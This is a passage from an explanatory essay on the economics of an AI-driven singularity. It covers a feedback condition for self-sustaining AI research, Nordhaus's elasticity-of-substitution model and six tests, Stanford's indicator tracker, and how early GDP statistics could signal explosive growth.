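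Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback itself. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration adds up all the ways in which better algorithms lead to further improvements:

direct effect + (effect on AI capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. For example, if the direct effect is 0.6 and the other two are 0.5 and 0.6, the total is 0.9 (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6), and progress would slow unless people or computing power were added.

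To apply this to real data, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' scores on many tests. They calculated that acceleration would become self-sustaining if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. A rough estimate, based on AI engineers' reports of how much the tools help them, is that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since the first coding agents appeared. The gain per point has been rising lately, so AI could cross the threshold soon.

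This is the best evidence so far for the mechanism in Kurzweil's law, though it shows that the feedback is getting stronger rather than that it has always been strong enough. It also concerns only AI research. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI could improve quickly at tasks such as optimising its own algorithms but more slowly at the much wider range of work that makes up the economy.

### When computing can speed up the economy

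In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) reports that the cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. Productivity growth didn't rise to match. He explains that an economy needs labour, energy and materials as well as information, so the effect of cheap computing depends on how far it can replace those other inputs.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the price of information falls by 1% relative to everything else and people increase their relative use of it by 2%, the elasticity is 2. As the price falls, information's share of spending grows if the elasticity is above 1, because the quantity rises by a larger percentage than the price falls, and shrinks if the elasticity is below 1.

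Suppose information products make up 10% of an economy's spending and everything else makes up 90%. Productivity grows by 20% a year in the information sector and 1% in the rest of the economy, and prices fall to match. The economy's growth rate is the average of these two rates, weighted by each sector's share of spending, so it starts at 2.9%.

| Elasticity | Information's share, year 20 | Growth, year 20 | Information's share, year 40 | Growth, year 40 |
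|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 2.9% | 10% | 2.9% |
| 1.5 | 43% | 9.1% | 83% | 16.8% |

Technology improves equally fast in all three rows. With an elasticity of 0.5, information becomes so cheap that people spend almost nothing on it, and the slow sector determines overall growth. With an elasticity of 1.5, overall growth climbs towards 20% a year but can't exceed it, because no sector grows faster than that.

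For growth without a limit, information has to replace other inputs in production as well as in what people buy. Firms can use computers to make more computers. If these can also do almost all the work that people do, output becomes proportional to the amount of capital multiplied by its productivity. Suppose that productivity improves at a rate *h* and firms reinvest a fixed share of output. Ignoring wear and tear, capital *K* then follows

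dK/dt = b · e^(ht) · K

where *b* is a constant. This has the same form as Kurzweil's equation with growing spending, so it too gives a double exponential. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post by Hanson, draws attention to a surprising feature of the result, which is that economic growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

Nordhaus ran a simulation with a constant labour force, an elasticity of 1.25 and technology that made capital 10% more productive each year. Economic growth rose slowly for decades, then exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Nearly all income went to capital, but wage growth still accelerated, reaching 200% a year by year 80.

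For consumer spending, the evidence suggests an elasticity below 1. Nordhaus compared prices and spending across 89 categories from 1929 to 2012 and found that the categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This shift slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information products gained share as a group, but the pattern wasn't consistent among them.

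The economist John Quiggin thinks the elasticity of demand for computing has been so close to 1 for decades that computing's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) reposted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book and applied the same reasoning to AI. If demand grows faster than prices fall, AI could take over the economy. Otherwise, it could transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave many others largely unchanged. He finds the second outcome slightly more plausible at present, but says nobody can tell for sure.

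A past elasticity may not apply to future AI, which could do kinds of work that earlier computers couldn't. In Nordhaus's example, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes pilots as a limit on output. But new technology also creates new tasks for people, so full automation may keep moving further away unless machines learn new tasks faster than the economy creates them.

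### Nordhaus's six tests

If the economy were approaching this kind of growth, several statistics should already be changing. Nordhaus checked six of them using US data, most of it ending between 2012 and 2015. He defined the Singularity as the point when economic growth passes 20% a year, and he estimated a date for it from each statistic that was trending in that direction.

| Expected sign | Result | Estimated date |
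|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | ambiguous | none |
| Rising productivity growth | negative | none |
| Rising share of income going to capital | positive | about 2100, plus or minus 20 years |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | negative | none |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | positive | more than 100 years away |
| Hidden productivity gains showing up outside information technology | negative | none |

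The elasticity was close to 1 in the economy as a whole, and the data couldn't show whether it was above or below 1. Total factor productivity growth rose from the late nineteenth century to a peak in the 1950s and then declined, averaging 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. The sixth test looked for unmeasured output. If official figures missed large improvements in computers, the industries that use computers should have seemed unusually productive, but most didn't.

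Both dates come from extending trends. In the simulation, growth passed 20% when capital received about 80% of income. Capital's actual share was about 40% and had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, so at that pace it would reach 80% around 2100. Nordhaus called this a primitive exercise. Part of the rise in capital's share may reflect housing or measurement error.

In his own model, the date depends heavily on the elasticity, σ, which his first test couldn't determine. The ratio of capital's income to labour's is proportional to effective capital per worker (capital adjusted for its improving productivity) raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. For capital's share of income to rise from 40% to 80%, that ratio must rise sixfold. This requires effective capital per worker to grow about 7,800-fold if σ is 1.25, but only 36-fold if σ is 2. At 13% growth a year, the first takes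 69 years and the second 28.

The tests give good reason to doubt that a broad acceleration was under way by the mid-2010s. They are much weaker evidence about 2050 or 2100, because extending the trends in a straight line means assuming that technology won't change how easily machines replace people.

### The Stanford tracker

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) turns Nordhaus's approach into a regular set of readings on 12 US indicators. It keeps his tests of productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital, and adds others such as output growth, real interest rates and electricity generation. It drops the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could move either way. It could rise if firms build many data centres before these produce much, then fall if machines later become far more productive.

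For each indicator, the researchers follow four steps:

1. They fit a straight trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allow for errors that persist from one period to the next.
2. They simulate many possible paths after 2019 on the assumption that the indicator stays at its 2010 trend level.
3. They compare the average of the latest year's data with the range of simulated results.
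4. They classify the indicator as strong evidence of transformation if it is at or above the 95th percentile, mild from the 80th to the 95th, neutral between the 20th and the 80th, and contradictory at or below the 20th.

The reading of July 1, 2026 classified six indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong evidence.

| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral | output growth; total factor productivity growth; labour productivity growth; capital's share along the supply chain in electronics; the highest such share in any industry; energy consumption |
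| Mild | real interest rates; computing and related equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research capital; electricity generation |
| Strong | capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) found "no decisive evidence of transformation". Its May reading had seven neutral indicators, three mild and two strong. The change was in real interest rates, which moved from neutral to mild. The tracker is meant to be updated monthly, but in late August the latest reading on the page was still July's.

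Six of the 12 indicators show positive signs. If nothing had changed since 2010, and the indicators moved independently, only two or three should be at or above the 80th percentile, and the chance of six or more would be about 2%. But the indicators overlap, since three of them measure information capital in different ways. The method also counts a trend that continues unchanged after 2010 as evidence of transformation. Both strong indicators were already rising before modern AI, so they could have reached this category without it.

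The three most direct measures of faster growth are all neutral. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), similarly finds that AI has had only small effects on overall productivity so far. The recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. AI's clearest effects are on investment, particularly in data centres and their chips.

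### How much warning the tests could give

Critics of this approach argue that economic statistics may look normal until shortly before a sudden change. AI could be improving very quickly inside a few companies while its share of the economy is still too small to affect the totals.

Suppose an AI sector starts at 0.1% of the economy's size and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2% a year. Total growth is only 2.7% in the fourth year and 3.4% in the fifth, well within the normal range. It then rises to 4.8%, 7.3% and 11.8% in the next three years. Economists watching GDP would have perhaps two or three years between the first unusually high figure and growth above 10%. A test based on a five-year average, which is better at ruling out false alarms, would detect the change even later.

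One indicator in the Stanford tracker, real interest rates, could give earlier warning. If people expected to be much richer soon, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer higher rates, so real rates should rise before growth does. They are somewhat high but within their historical range, which suggests that investors don't expect explosive growth soon. Investors could be wrong, and rates can also rise for other reasons, such as government borrowing.

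Data from AI companies would be more useful for detecting a feedback early. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Economists could then estimate, before the effects appeared in GDP, whether the total feedback had passed 1.

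Growth could also speed up before capital's share of income reaches the 80% that Nordhaus used to date the Singularity. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model the US economy up to 2030 under different assumptions about AI. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, GDP grows by 15% a year, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Capital's share would then be about 55%, still far below 80%, but the economy would already be growing several times faster than it does now.
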